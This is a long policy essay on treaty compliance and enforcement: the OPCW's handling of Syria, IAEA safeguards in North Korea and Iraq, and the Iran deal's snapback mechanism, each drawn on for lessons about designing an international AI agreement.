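According to Ralf Trapp's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), the negotiators spent a great deal of time on challenge inspections. Trapp advised on the negotiations and then worked for the OPCW for 13 years. No party had ever requested a challenge inspection when he wrote, and there seems to have been no request since. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to set a precedent by requesting one. The Secretariat must nevertheless stay ready to conduct one, and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) is one of its reports on that readiness.

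Trapp's explanation for the Syrian case is that governments thought the political risk was too high and worried that a botched first inspection would discredit the procedure. The problem gets worse with time, because the longer a procedure goes unused, the more dramatic its first use becomes.

Governments also had easier options. When members were late with their paperwork in the early years, the OPCW offered them help and avoided the word "non-compliance". Trapp thinks these cooperative methods worked reasonably well, if slowly. Members generally raised more serious concerns with each other in private or with the Council, without starting the procedure for penalties.

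Some governments preferred to act without requesting an inspection, even when they were certain of a violation. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never asked for an inspection. In April 2018, a US-led coalition fired missiles at Syrian sites that it linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question raised by Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist: if the United States knew enough about these sites to bomb them, why didn't it first ask for an inspection? The Pentagon acknowledged that Syria had probably kept some ability to use chemical agents after the strikes.

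Britain made a similar choice after the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018. It ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm which agent had been used. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme, but Britain never formally pursued this at the OPCW.

The threat of challenge inspections evidently didn't deter Syria from cheating. It may deter some other states even if no one ever requests an inspection, but that is hard to test. Under the blocking rule, a complainant didn't have to win votes for an inspection, but it could still be reluctant to ask for one.

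### Penalties and courts under Articles XII and XIV

Article XII covers what happens after a problem is found. The Council first asks the state concerned to fix it by a deadline. If the state doesn't, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, suspend some of the state's rights until it complies. Where a banned activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend that members take collective measures. Trapp notes that these can't include force, which only the UN Security Council can authorise. In particularly grave cases, the Conference must inform the Security Council and the General Assembly.

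These remedies are fairly weak. The Conference can't expel a member state, because the treaty forbids it. It can only recommend collective measures, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto anything stronger.

Article XIV covers disputes about what the treaty means or how it applies. The parties to such a dispute must consult, and they can take it to the International Court of Justice only if both consent. The Conference or the Council can ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises this. Article XIV does not affect the procedures in Articles IX and XII. Trapp explains that this stops a state from using a legal dispute to bypass those procedures.

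The Convention therefore has a fast, compulsory procedure for questions of fact, but its procedure for questions of law is slow and the respondent can refuse it. At least one draft AI treaty borrows these articles, so it would have the same weakness in legal disputes, such as how to count the compute used in a distributed training run.

### A timetable for one state

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a densely populated area near Damascus. Western governments threatened to attack Syria, but Russia and the United States averted the attack with a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention within weeks. Trapp calls the period that followed "coercive compliance", because Syria had not really joined voluntarily.

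The Council turned the Russian–American plan into a binding programme on 27 September 2013. The treaty had given the original possessors of chemical weapons ten years to destroy them, with possible extensions to fifteen, but Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and everything else by mid-2014. The decision also gave inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites". Any party could name a further site, and the Secretariat would inspect it unless the Director-General thought this unwarranted or consultations had resolved the matter. The Council could not stop such an inspection, so Trapp considers the provision much stronger than an ordinary challenge inspection.

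The Syrian arrangement was a target-specific procedure added to a symmetric treaty. It worked for the weapons Syria had declared, which a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations eliminated in about a year. But no party ever used the special right to name further sites, even though that right was well suited to finding undeclared weapons.

Russia and the United States, both more powerful than Syria, had received gentler treatment shortly before. By 2011 it was clear that they would miss the final 2012 deadline for destroying their own stockpiles. The members negotiated for over a year and agreed on new timetables, regular reports and visits by the Council. The decision contains the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble. Some members briefly raised Article XII, but the idea was dropped as unwise. Leniency was probably sensible, since both countries were at least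 destroying declared weapons under inspection, but the Council would probably not have spent a year negotiating such tactful wording for Syria.

### Investigators who needed permission

Reports of new attacks with toxic chemicals appeared in 2014, along with doubts about whether Syria had declared everything. The Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, and a second team to examine the declaration. He set up both teams by agreement with the Syrian government, and the Council endorsed them afterwards.

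This got inspectors into the country without a confrontation, but members had never negotiated the teams' terms of reference or agreed on a standard of proof. The teams depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and their conclusions were easy to attack. When the mission reported on an alleged chlorine attack in Douma in April 2018, Russia and Syria objected to its choice of laboratories and witnesses, called some findings mere probabilities, and accused it of double standards.

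The Fact-Finding Mission's mandate did not include identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks. In 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to do that. The mechanism blamed some of the attacks on the Syrian armed forces. Russia then vetoed several attempts to renew the mechanism's mandate, which ended in November 2017.

The OPCW's Council also failed to agree that autumn on either of two proposed decisions. Iran and Russia proposed one that questioned the investigators' integrity and their findings on an attack at Khan Shaykhun. Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States proposed another that blamed Syria for the attack and listed what it had to do to return to compliance.

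### The votes of 2018, 2020 and 2021

After the Salisbury attack, Britain campaigned for the OPCW to have its own power to name perpetrators. A special session of the Conference approved this in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 152 states attending. The Secretariat was to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the Director-General could provide expertise to any other member that asked for help identifying an attacker. The Secretariat created an Investigation and Identification Team for the Syrian cases. China and Russia tried to reopen the matter that November and lost by 82 votes to 30. The Conference also had to vote on the budget, which included money for the team and passed by 99 to 27.

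The team's first report came out in April 2020. *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, an opinion piece by Abdulghany on the website of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, summarises its findings on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. This was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

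The Council responded in July 2020 with a decision adopted by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. The 29 votes in favor were one more than it needed. The decision gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any remaining chemical weapons, and correct its original 2013 declaration. Abdulghany says Syria did none of these things.

In April 2021 France proposed suspending some of Syria's rights, on behalf of 46 countries, the Oman Observer reported. The Conference adopted the proposal by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to AFP figures carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China, Iran and Syria voted against. Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Council, and its rights to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in either body. It remained a member with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and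 submit documents.

The treaty requires two-thirds of members "present and voting", which in practice excludes those who abstain. If abstentions had counted, the 87 votes in favour would have been 64 per cent of 136, and the motion would have failed. Those 87 states were also less than half of the OPCW's members.

### Cooperation after Assad

The suspension did not bring the Assad government into compliance. It was still in place when rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, and the OPCW's Council later described the previous 11 years as a period of obstruction. The new authorities soon opened sites, granted interviews and accepted the OPCW's mandates, including the one to identify perpetrators. Syria's delegate told the Security Council that inspectors had made eight deployments to 23 sites by the end of 2025. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s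 Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared.

The members then had to decide how to end the suspension when Syria had not met the conditions for lifting it. Under the 2021 decision, it would last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure demanded in 2020. He was still reporting monthly, and the OPCW (2026) report for April was the 151st on Syria's chemical weapons since 2013. Completing the measures could have taken years, partly because the new government had inherited incomplete records and few experts on the programme.

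The members therefore changed the test for restoring Syria's rights. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued. It also dropped a requirement to inspect two Syrian research sites twice a year, and renamed the agenda item to refer to "Assad-Era" weapons. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference then authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". Both decisions contain a clause saying they set no precedent.

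In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to AP (2026), and in June Syria amended its declaration. The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July. DW reported that 67 states sponsored the decision and that the Council adopted it by consensus. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration were still unresolved ten days before the decision.

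In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria said in November that it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. It has its vote back but is still subject to some exceptional measures. It has requested a timetable for completing the inspections and ending those measures, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

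### Did the majority rewrite the treaty?

Russia and its allies mainly complained that the OPCW had gone beyond the treaty and was singling out Syria for political reasons.

The first complaint concerns the 2018 vote. Some members argued that a power to name perpetrators was so new that it amounted to an amendment. If it did, the Conference used the wrong procedure, because the treaty requires a majority of all parties to vote for an amendment and none to vote against. Russia could then have defeated it alone. As an ordinary decision, it passed despite 24 votes against. Critics also suggested that the power intruded on the Security Council's role.

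In reply, the majority can cite Article VIII, which lets the Conference "take decisions on any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention" and requires it to review compliance. The treaty also already provided for investigations of alleged use, which Trapp says are meant to trace the origin of the weapons if possible. The new team gathered information and, unlike a court, left the Council and the Conference to decide what followed. Trapp regards the decisions that created the team as legally binding, but says they go beyond the traditional understanding of how disarmament treaties deal with violations, and he expected legal controversy.

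The majority seems to have the stronger argument. An organisation that must review compliance with a ban on using a weapon has an obvious interest in knowing who used it. The 2021 suspension is even easier to defend, because Article XII explicitly provides for it and the Council had followed the required steps of a request, a deadline and a recommendation. The Conference could have settled the matter by seeking an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. It apparently never sought one, so the majority alone ruled on its own powers.

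The complaint about selectivity has more merit. Syria did get a shorter timetable, more intrusive inspections and a harsher response to its failures than Russia or the United States. But Russia was responsible for much of this, because it negotiated the 2013 plan, which singled out Syria far more openly than the later votes did. Syria was also a different kind of case, since its government had apparently gassed its own population while belonging to the treaty, whereas Russia and the United States were late in destroying old stocks. A fairer test would be how the OPCW treats a comparable violation by a powerful state. Salisbury might have provided that test, but Britain didn't start the formal procedure, so the members never had to decide.

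Russia's more recent complaints are about who sits on the Council. It lost its seat in 2023, when it fell one vote short of the 66 it needed. In November 2026 it got 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* quotes the Russian ambassador as saying afterwards that a bloc of allied countries could change the Convention "as it wishes". This is exaggerated, because the bloc he described holds just over a third of the seats, which is enough to block most Council decisions but not to make them. But a state that keeps losing votes on substance can also lose its seat on the Council, without any finding that it broke a rule.

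### What majority rule gained and lost

Majority voting produced a finding and a remedy against Syria even though Russia protected it on the Security Council. Russia could end an investigation there with its veto, but at the OPCW it was one of 15 states that voted against suspension. Defeating the 87 votes in favour would have taken 44 votes against, so 29 of the 34 states that abstained would have had to oppose suspension too. Neither the US–Soviet commissions nor the Security Council could have reached this outcome.

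The finding may have mattered more than the penalty. The 2018 decision told the Secretariat to preserve its evidence and share it with UN investigators, who can pass it on to national prosecutors. The evidence against Assad's government remained useful after that government fell. The suspension seems to have achieved little while Assad was in power. A government willing to use sarin on its own towns was unlikely to give in to regain a vote at the OPCW. The new government may have cooperated partly to regain Syria's rights, but it also wanted to end the country's wider isolation. The day before the Council's decision, Washington announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

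As a result, the OPCW lost its habit of deciding by consensus. The Council had worked almost entirely by consensus for about 15 years, which was slow and sometimes meant avoiding decisions, but kept the support of nearly all members. By late 2018 members were voting on the budget, and a conference to review the treaty ended without an agreed final document, partly because of Syria and Salisbury. Some of this would have happened anyway, given relations between Russia and the West. Consensus had also protected Syria in 2017, so by then it was of little use for enforcing the treaty.

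Neither Syria nor Russia left the convention, though any party can withdraw with 90 days' notice, and Russia was still campaigning for a Council seat in late 2026. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants majority voting in an AI agreement. But the penalty was light and fell on a small state that had joined under threat of attack. The most likely respondents under an AI agreement are the United States and China, and either might refuse to join if a two-thirds vote could suspend its rights.

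The Convention's inspection rules would suit AI better than its penalties because they work faster. A ten-day deadline for replying, followed by an inspection at 12 hours' notice, could catch the 29-day training run described earlier while it was still under way. The penalty for the Ltamenah attacks came four years after they happened.

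## Nuclear safeguards in North Korea and Iraq

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes and requires inspections in only one. North Korea and Iraq both belonged to the inspected class, and each ended up with an arrangement written for it alone. North Korea accepted its arrangement in exchange for oil and reactors, while the UN Security Council imposed one on Iraq after the country lost a war.

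### Two classes of member

UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on their peaceful nuclear material.

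The five nuclear states have duties too. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, and Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. But the treaty assigns nobody to check compliance with these duties, so no inspector can report a nuclear state for keeping its weapons. The five, who also hold the vetoes on the Security Council, can block any change to this arrangement because an amendment needs the approval of all of them.

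The procedure is symmetric in form among states without nuclear weapons. Japan and North Korea signed safeguards agreements based on the same model, and either could face the same finding.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can cut off the IAEA's own technical assistance, but as Wasil and colleagues point out, the Security Council decides on sanctions and military action.

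The Board can also act when it isn't sure what happened. Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb, so the negotiators of the model agreement didn't demand proof of one. The Board can report a state if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. If a state refuses to answer questions, the remaining doubt can count against it, whereas deadlock in the US–Soviet commissions favoured the respondent.

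Carlson thinks the Board needs evidence that makes diversion more likely than not, rather than ignorance alone, and that the IAEA must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. But he says the IAEA's members have never agreed on a definition of "non-compliance". An accused state also can't appeal. North Korea's agreement sent most disputes to a three-member tribunal whose decisions were binding, but it excluded disputes about this kind of finding.

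By 2022 the Board had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but it has no deadline for doing so. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the Board waited until September 2026 to refer a finding it had made against Iran in June 2025.

### Plutonium that didn't match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it about 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but it took more than six years and faced no penalty for the delay. In May 1992 it declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium that it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

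Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the radioactive waste left over from the process. The two should have matched but didn't, which suggested that there had been several operations. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Director General Hans Blix compared them to two odd gloves. Somewhere there had to be waste that matched the declared plutonium, and plutonium that matched the declared waste. The inspectors couldn't tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

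A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the IAEA looked for the waste. In September 1992, two of its officials visited a suspicious building and saw a single storey containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed another storey underneath, which the North Koreans had since hidden by landscaping. At another site, they had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees and shrubs on top. Blix said the store's layout was very similar to a waste site near Baghdad, which his inspectors knew from their work in Iraq.

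The IAEA first asked for an informal visit because it had never carried out a "special inspection" of an undeclared site and thought asking for one would be more dramatic. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The Board examined the satellite pictures in a closed session and backed him on 25 February without a vote. On 12 March, North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request.

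This worked much better than the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which no government has ever requested. One reason may be that an international official made the request, so no government had to formally accuse another. But much of the evidence still came from one of North Korea's enemies, and North Korea used that to its advantage.

In its withdrawal statement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea accused the United States of fabricating intelligence and the IAEA of applying "dual criteria". It also complained that the IAEA had ignored its demand for inspections of American nuclear bases in South Korea. The fabrication charge is weak, because the mismatch came from the IAEA's own samples and North Korea refused the further sampling that might have cleared it. The complaint about unequal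 treatment has more substance, because the NPT gave the IAEA no right to look for American weapons anywhere.

The two Koreas had a more symmetric alternative in their joint declaration of January 1992 (reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*), which banned nuclear weapons on both sides of the border in identical terms. But they never agreed on how to inspect each other, so the declaration produced no findings.

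### What the notice of withdrawal changed

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Before 1993, North Korea could stay in the treaty with little risk, because inspectors saw only what it had declared. The special inspection made staying much riskier, since it might have exposed hidden plutonium. Leaving still seemed fairly safe. In May 1993 the Security Council responded by calling on North Korea to comply, but imposed no penalty.

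The notice also gave North Korea something to bargain with. The United States opened talks, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the usual Western view was that North Korea was still a member with all its obligations, but North Korea claimed that it had left and had only put its departure on hold during the talks.

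For the next year North Korea admitted inspectors only to maintain seals and cameras. In a document circulated by the United Nations (1994), it cited a message from the chief American negotiator as proof that Washington had accepted these limits. Blix had told the Board in December 1993 that inspections this narrow gave no meaningful assurance. A state that negotiates separately with its accuser can play the accuser off against the inspectors, and North Korea seems to have tried this.

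In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA's Board then used almost the only penalty it had, suspending all non-medical technical assistance. This removed one of the few benefits that North Korea still got from membership, and three days later the country quit the agency.

### A bargain written for one state

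A visit by former President Carter in June 1994 calmed the crisis, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and plutonium plant, and eventually dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would build two modern reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The United States also promised assurances that it would not threaten North Korea with nuclear weapons.

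North Korea now gained more by staying than by leaving, because the oil arrived every year and the reactors would come only if it kept to the deal. The IAEA kept inspectors at the main site continuously to monitor the freeze.

The drawback was a long delay in resolving the original dispute. North Korea didn't have to account for its past plutonium until shortly before the consortium delivered the key nuclear components. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues. The IAEA calculated that it needed three to four years to check the 1992 declaration, and the consortium expected to deliver the components in mid-2005. North Korea therefore had to let the checks begin by about mid-2002, but it wouldn't even discuss a programme for them.

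The Americans were late too. The Framework's target date for finishing the first reactor was 2003, but the builders didn't pour its concrete until August 2002. Each side could point to the other's delays, and the Framework had no body to decide who had broken it.

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea later denied admitting it, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries from December 2002. Later that month North Korea ended the freeze, cut the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. Stopping the oil was an understandable response to cheating, but it also took away the only material benefit North Korea was receiving, because the reactors were still years away.

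The Framework rewarded a state for breaking the rules, as its critics say, and other states may have noticed. But the freeze kept the known plutonium plant idle for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors it had been building. The Framework probably did more to limit the number of bombs than the Board's finding did, although it failed to establish what North Korea had done before 1992.

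### Withdrawal, a test and sanctions

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Many governments rejected this argument, but the treaty has no body to rule on it. The IAEA's Board reported the matter to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions over the withdrawal, and North Korea learned that it could leave with few consequences.

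North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade with the country in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries. The Council also told North Korea to return to the NPT and give up its nuclear weapons.

By then the penalties could no longer affect whether North Korea built a bomb. They made staying outside the treaty worse for North Korea, but returning would have meant surrendering a weapon it already had. It conducted five more nuclear tests by 2017. Laura Rockwood, who helped negotiate the 1992 safeguards agreement, told NK News that North Korea was unlikely to invite inspectors back except as part of a "package deal".

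*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no publicly known case of a state acquiring nuclear weapons while it belonged to the NPT. That good record depends on counting North Korea as having left the treaty.

### Inspection imposed on Iraq

Iraq also belonged to the NPT, and before the 1991 Gulf War the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites. The agency missed a large secret weapons programme, as Baker notes, because safeguards then focused on material that states had declared. Governments later strengthened the rules, partly in response.

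After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme, and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council made the IAEA responsible for the nuclear programme and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest, and inspectors were allowed to go anywhere.

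This was a target-specific procedure in almost every respect. Only Iraq could be the respondent. The main penalty, an embargo on Iraq's exports (mostly oil), was already in force and would remain until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Any permanent member could veto that agreement, so deadlock kept the sanctions in place.

Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots at a team photographing trucks loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment, and in September they held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents about the nuclear programme. UNSCOM nevertheless supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, about 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 48 long-range missiles.

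UNSCOM took longer to uncover Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq denied having made any until July 1995, by which time UNSCOM had evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. That month Iraq admitted to producing the agents, but it admitted to filling weapons with them only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the programmes, defected in August. UNSCOM destroyed the main production plant in 1996.

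### Why cooperation broke down

Iraq's concealment was the most obvious reason. The government kept inspectors out of sensitive sites, including presidential palaces, and its earlier lies made its later declarations hard to believe.

But the United States had also weakened Iraq's incentive to comply. In 1997 Secretary of State Albright said that Washington did not agree with governments that wanted to lift the sanctions once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Since the United States could veto their removal, Saddam had reason to think that full disclosure would not get the sanctions lifted while he stayed in power. Iraq also accused UNSCOM of spying, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

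Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August 1998 and ended all dealings with UNSCOM in October. It backed down in November under threat of attack, but in December UNSCOM's chairman reported that it still wasn't cooperating fully. The inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and UNSCOM never returned.

A successor body resumed inspections in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time of the American-led invasion the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, a large US-led team, then searched the country without Iraqi obstruction. It found only scattered old munitions, and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year, and given up its biological programme by 1996. It also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended and wanted Iran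 to suspect that he still had them.

The inspections had therefore worked much better than most governments believed in 2003. Together with the sanctions, they disarmed a hostile government that had lied to inspectors for years. But they failed to settle the dispute, which ended in war even though Iraq had largely complied with the demand to disarm. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it couldn't prove that they were gone, and under Resolution 687 the doubt counted against it.

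An AI agreement could produce a similar problem, because a state that secretly deletes a prohibited model can't easily show that it didn't keep a copy. Copying a model is also much easier than hiding 38,000 munitions.

### Could either arrangement apply to a state with advanced AI?

Nobody could impose a resolution like 687 on the United States or China. Resolution 687 required a defeated country, a united Security Council and an embargo that other states would enforce, and both governments can veto Council resolutions. A smaller state that imports its AI chips would be more exposed, because suppliers could refuse to sell it more until it accepted inspections. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews several proposals to control chips in roughly this way and warns that they depend on a "club" of advanced states and could deepen global inequality, as critics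 say the nuclear rules have done.

A bargain like the Agreed Framework is more plausible, since the target agrees to it. Access to chips could take the place of the oil and reactors. North Korea's experience suggests delivering the benefits steadily, having a third party decide whether either side has cheated, and not leaving the hardest inspection until last. But a rich state that makes its own chips would need a much bigger reward than fuel oil, and it isn't clear what anyone could offer.

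A freeze on AI would also protect less than a nuclear freeze. Inspectors in North Korea could seal spent fuel, and the plutonium stayed inside while the seals held. Inspectors could shut down a computing cluster, but an already trained model would still run elsewhere. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model.

An AI treaty could copy the NPT's division into two classes by exempting the leading AI states from findings and subjecting everyone else to them. This would give the United States and China a procedure for disputes with third countries but not with each other, even though they are the states most likely to train the most dangerous models. The division may still be the most tempting part of the NPT to copy. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers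 were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If the United States and China reached that point over AI, they might well agree on a two-class treaty.

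## The Iran nuclear deal and the return of UN sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, resembled both earlier arrangements. Iran accepted limits in exchange for benefits, as North Korea had in 1994, and it faced UN sanctions that would apply whenever the Security Council was deadlocked, as Iraq had. The other participants were the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union.

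Under the deal, Iran could complain about any of the other seven participants, and any of them could complain about Iran. But the strongest remedy, known as snapback, could be used only against Iran. It would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025. The United States had abandoned the deal more than seven years earlier and faced no penalty under it.

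### From complaint to sanctions in 65 days

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal, which is annexed to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), set out the dispute procedure. The resolution endorsed the deal and gave parts of it legal force. A complaint went first to the Joint Commission, which included all the participants.

| Stage | Time allowed | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The Joint Commission discusses the complaint | 15 days | Any participant could take it to the foreign ministers, and either side could ask for an advisory board |
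| The foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both consider it | 15 days | The complaint returned to the Joint Commission |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | The complainant could stop keeping some or all of its commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both |
| The Security Council votes on keeping the sanctions off | 30 days | The sanctions returned unless the Council adopted the resolution |

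The advisory board was optional, and its opinion was non-binding. Each side would appoint one member, and the third would be independent. The Joint Commission and the ministers could extend their own deadlines, but only by consensus. Hickey (2020), in *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, calculated that sanctions could return in as few as 65 days. This is fast for diplomacy, but more than twice as long as the 29-day training run described earlier.

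At the end of the first 35 days, the complainant decided whether the problem amounted to "significant non-performance", without needing a finding from anyone else. By contrast, suspending Syria's rights at the OPCW had required a two-thirds vote.

Iran also had a separate route for complaints about sanctions relief, its main concern. According to Mallard and Sabet's *Compliance and Enforcement* (2021), a study for UNIDIR, Iran could first consult the country concerned, with no deadline, and then go to a working group that had 30 working days to resolve the complaint. The complaint would reach the Joint Commission only after that.

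The Commission usually decided by consensus, but five of its eight members could settle a dispute over inspectors' access to a suspected Iranian site. The United States, the three European countries and the EU held five votes, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left, the remaining four were one vote short.

### A veto that restores sanctions

The Security Council normally needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran with a veto. To prevent this, the negotiators had the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions off, as set out in the resolution text reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). If no member proposes a resolution to keep them off within ten days of a complainant's notice, the Council's president must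 do so. If the Council hasn't adopted it within 30 days of the notice, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again at midnight.

Britain, France and the United States could therefore each restore the sanctions alone, by sending a notice and then vetoing the resolution that would have prevented their return. The complainant could also stop the process within the 30 days by telling the Council that the parties had resolved the issue. Contracts signed before the sanctions returned could not be penalized retroactively if they complied with the deal.

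The resolution lets any "participant State" send a notice, and it lists Iran as a participant. But if Iran had sent a notice against the United States, the Council would have voted on whether to keep sanctions off Iran, so the only possible penalty would have fallen on Iran.

Iran's real remedy was to stop keeping its commitments. In paragraph 26, Iran warned that it would do so, in whole or in part, if the United States or the EU reimposed the sanctions they had lifted. But a state that resumes enriching uranium looks like a violator whatever its reasons, and gives the other side grounds for a complaint.

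Snapback would also have expired on 18 October 2025 if nobody had used it by then. Resolution 2231 would have ended, and the Council would have dropped Iran's nuclear programme from its agenda. Some of Iran's commitments, including the limit on its uranium stockpile, were supposed to last until early 2031, about five years after the main penalty for breaking them would have lapsed.

### The United States leaves the deal

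President Trump ended American participation on 8 May 2018, while Iran was complying. He restored and then extended American sanctions without first making a complaint or using snapback. He didn't need to, because American sanctions could do most of the damage by themselves. Secondary sanctions threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran (Rosaleen Carroll, Stimson Center, 2024). European governments created a payment channel to keep trade going, but their companies wouldn't risk losing the American market.

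Iran says it complained two days after Trump's announcement. In a letter circulated at the IAEA as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Foreign Minister Araghchi points out that the Joint Commission met on 25 May 2018, and again at ministerial level on 6 July. The EU official who coordinated the Commission later recognised only two formal complaints, both from 2020. It isn't clear how much the complaint's formal status mattered, because the United States, which Iran was complaining about, no longer sat on the Commission.

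Iran kept to the limits for another year while the remaining participants tried to save its trade. In May 2019 it began to exceed the limits in stages, citing paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal, and said it would reverse each step if the other participants delivered the promised sanctions relief. By November it had 372 kilograms of enriched uranium, against a limit of 300, and was enriching uranium to 4.5 per cent, above the permitted 3.67.

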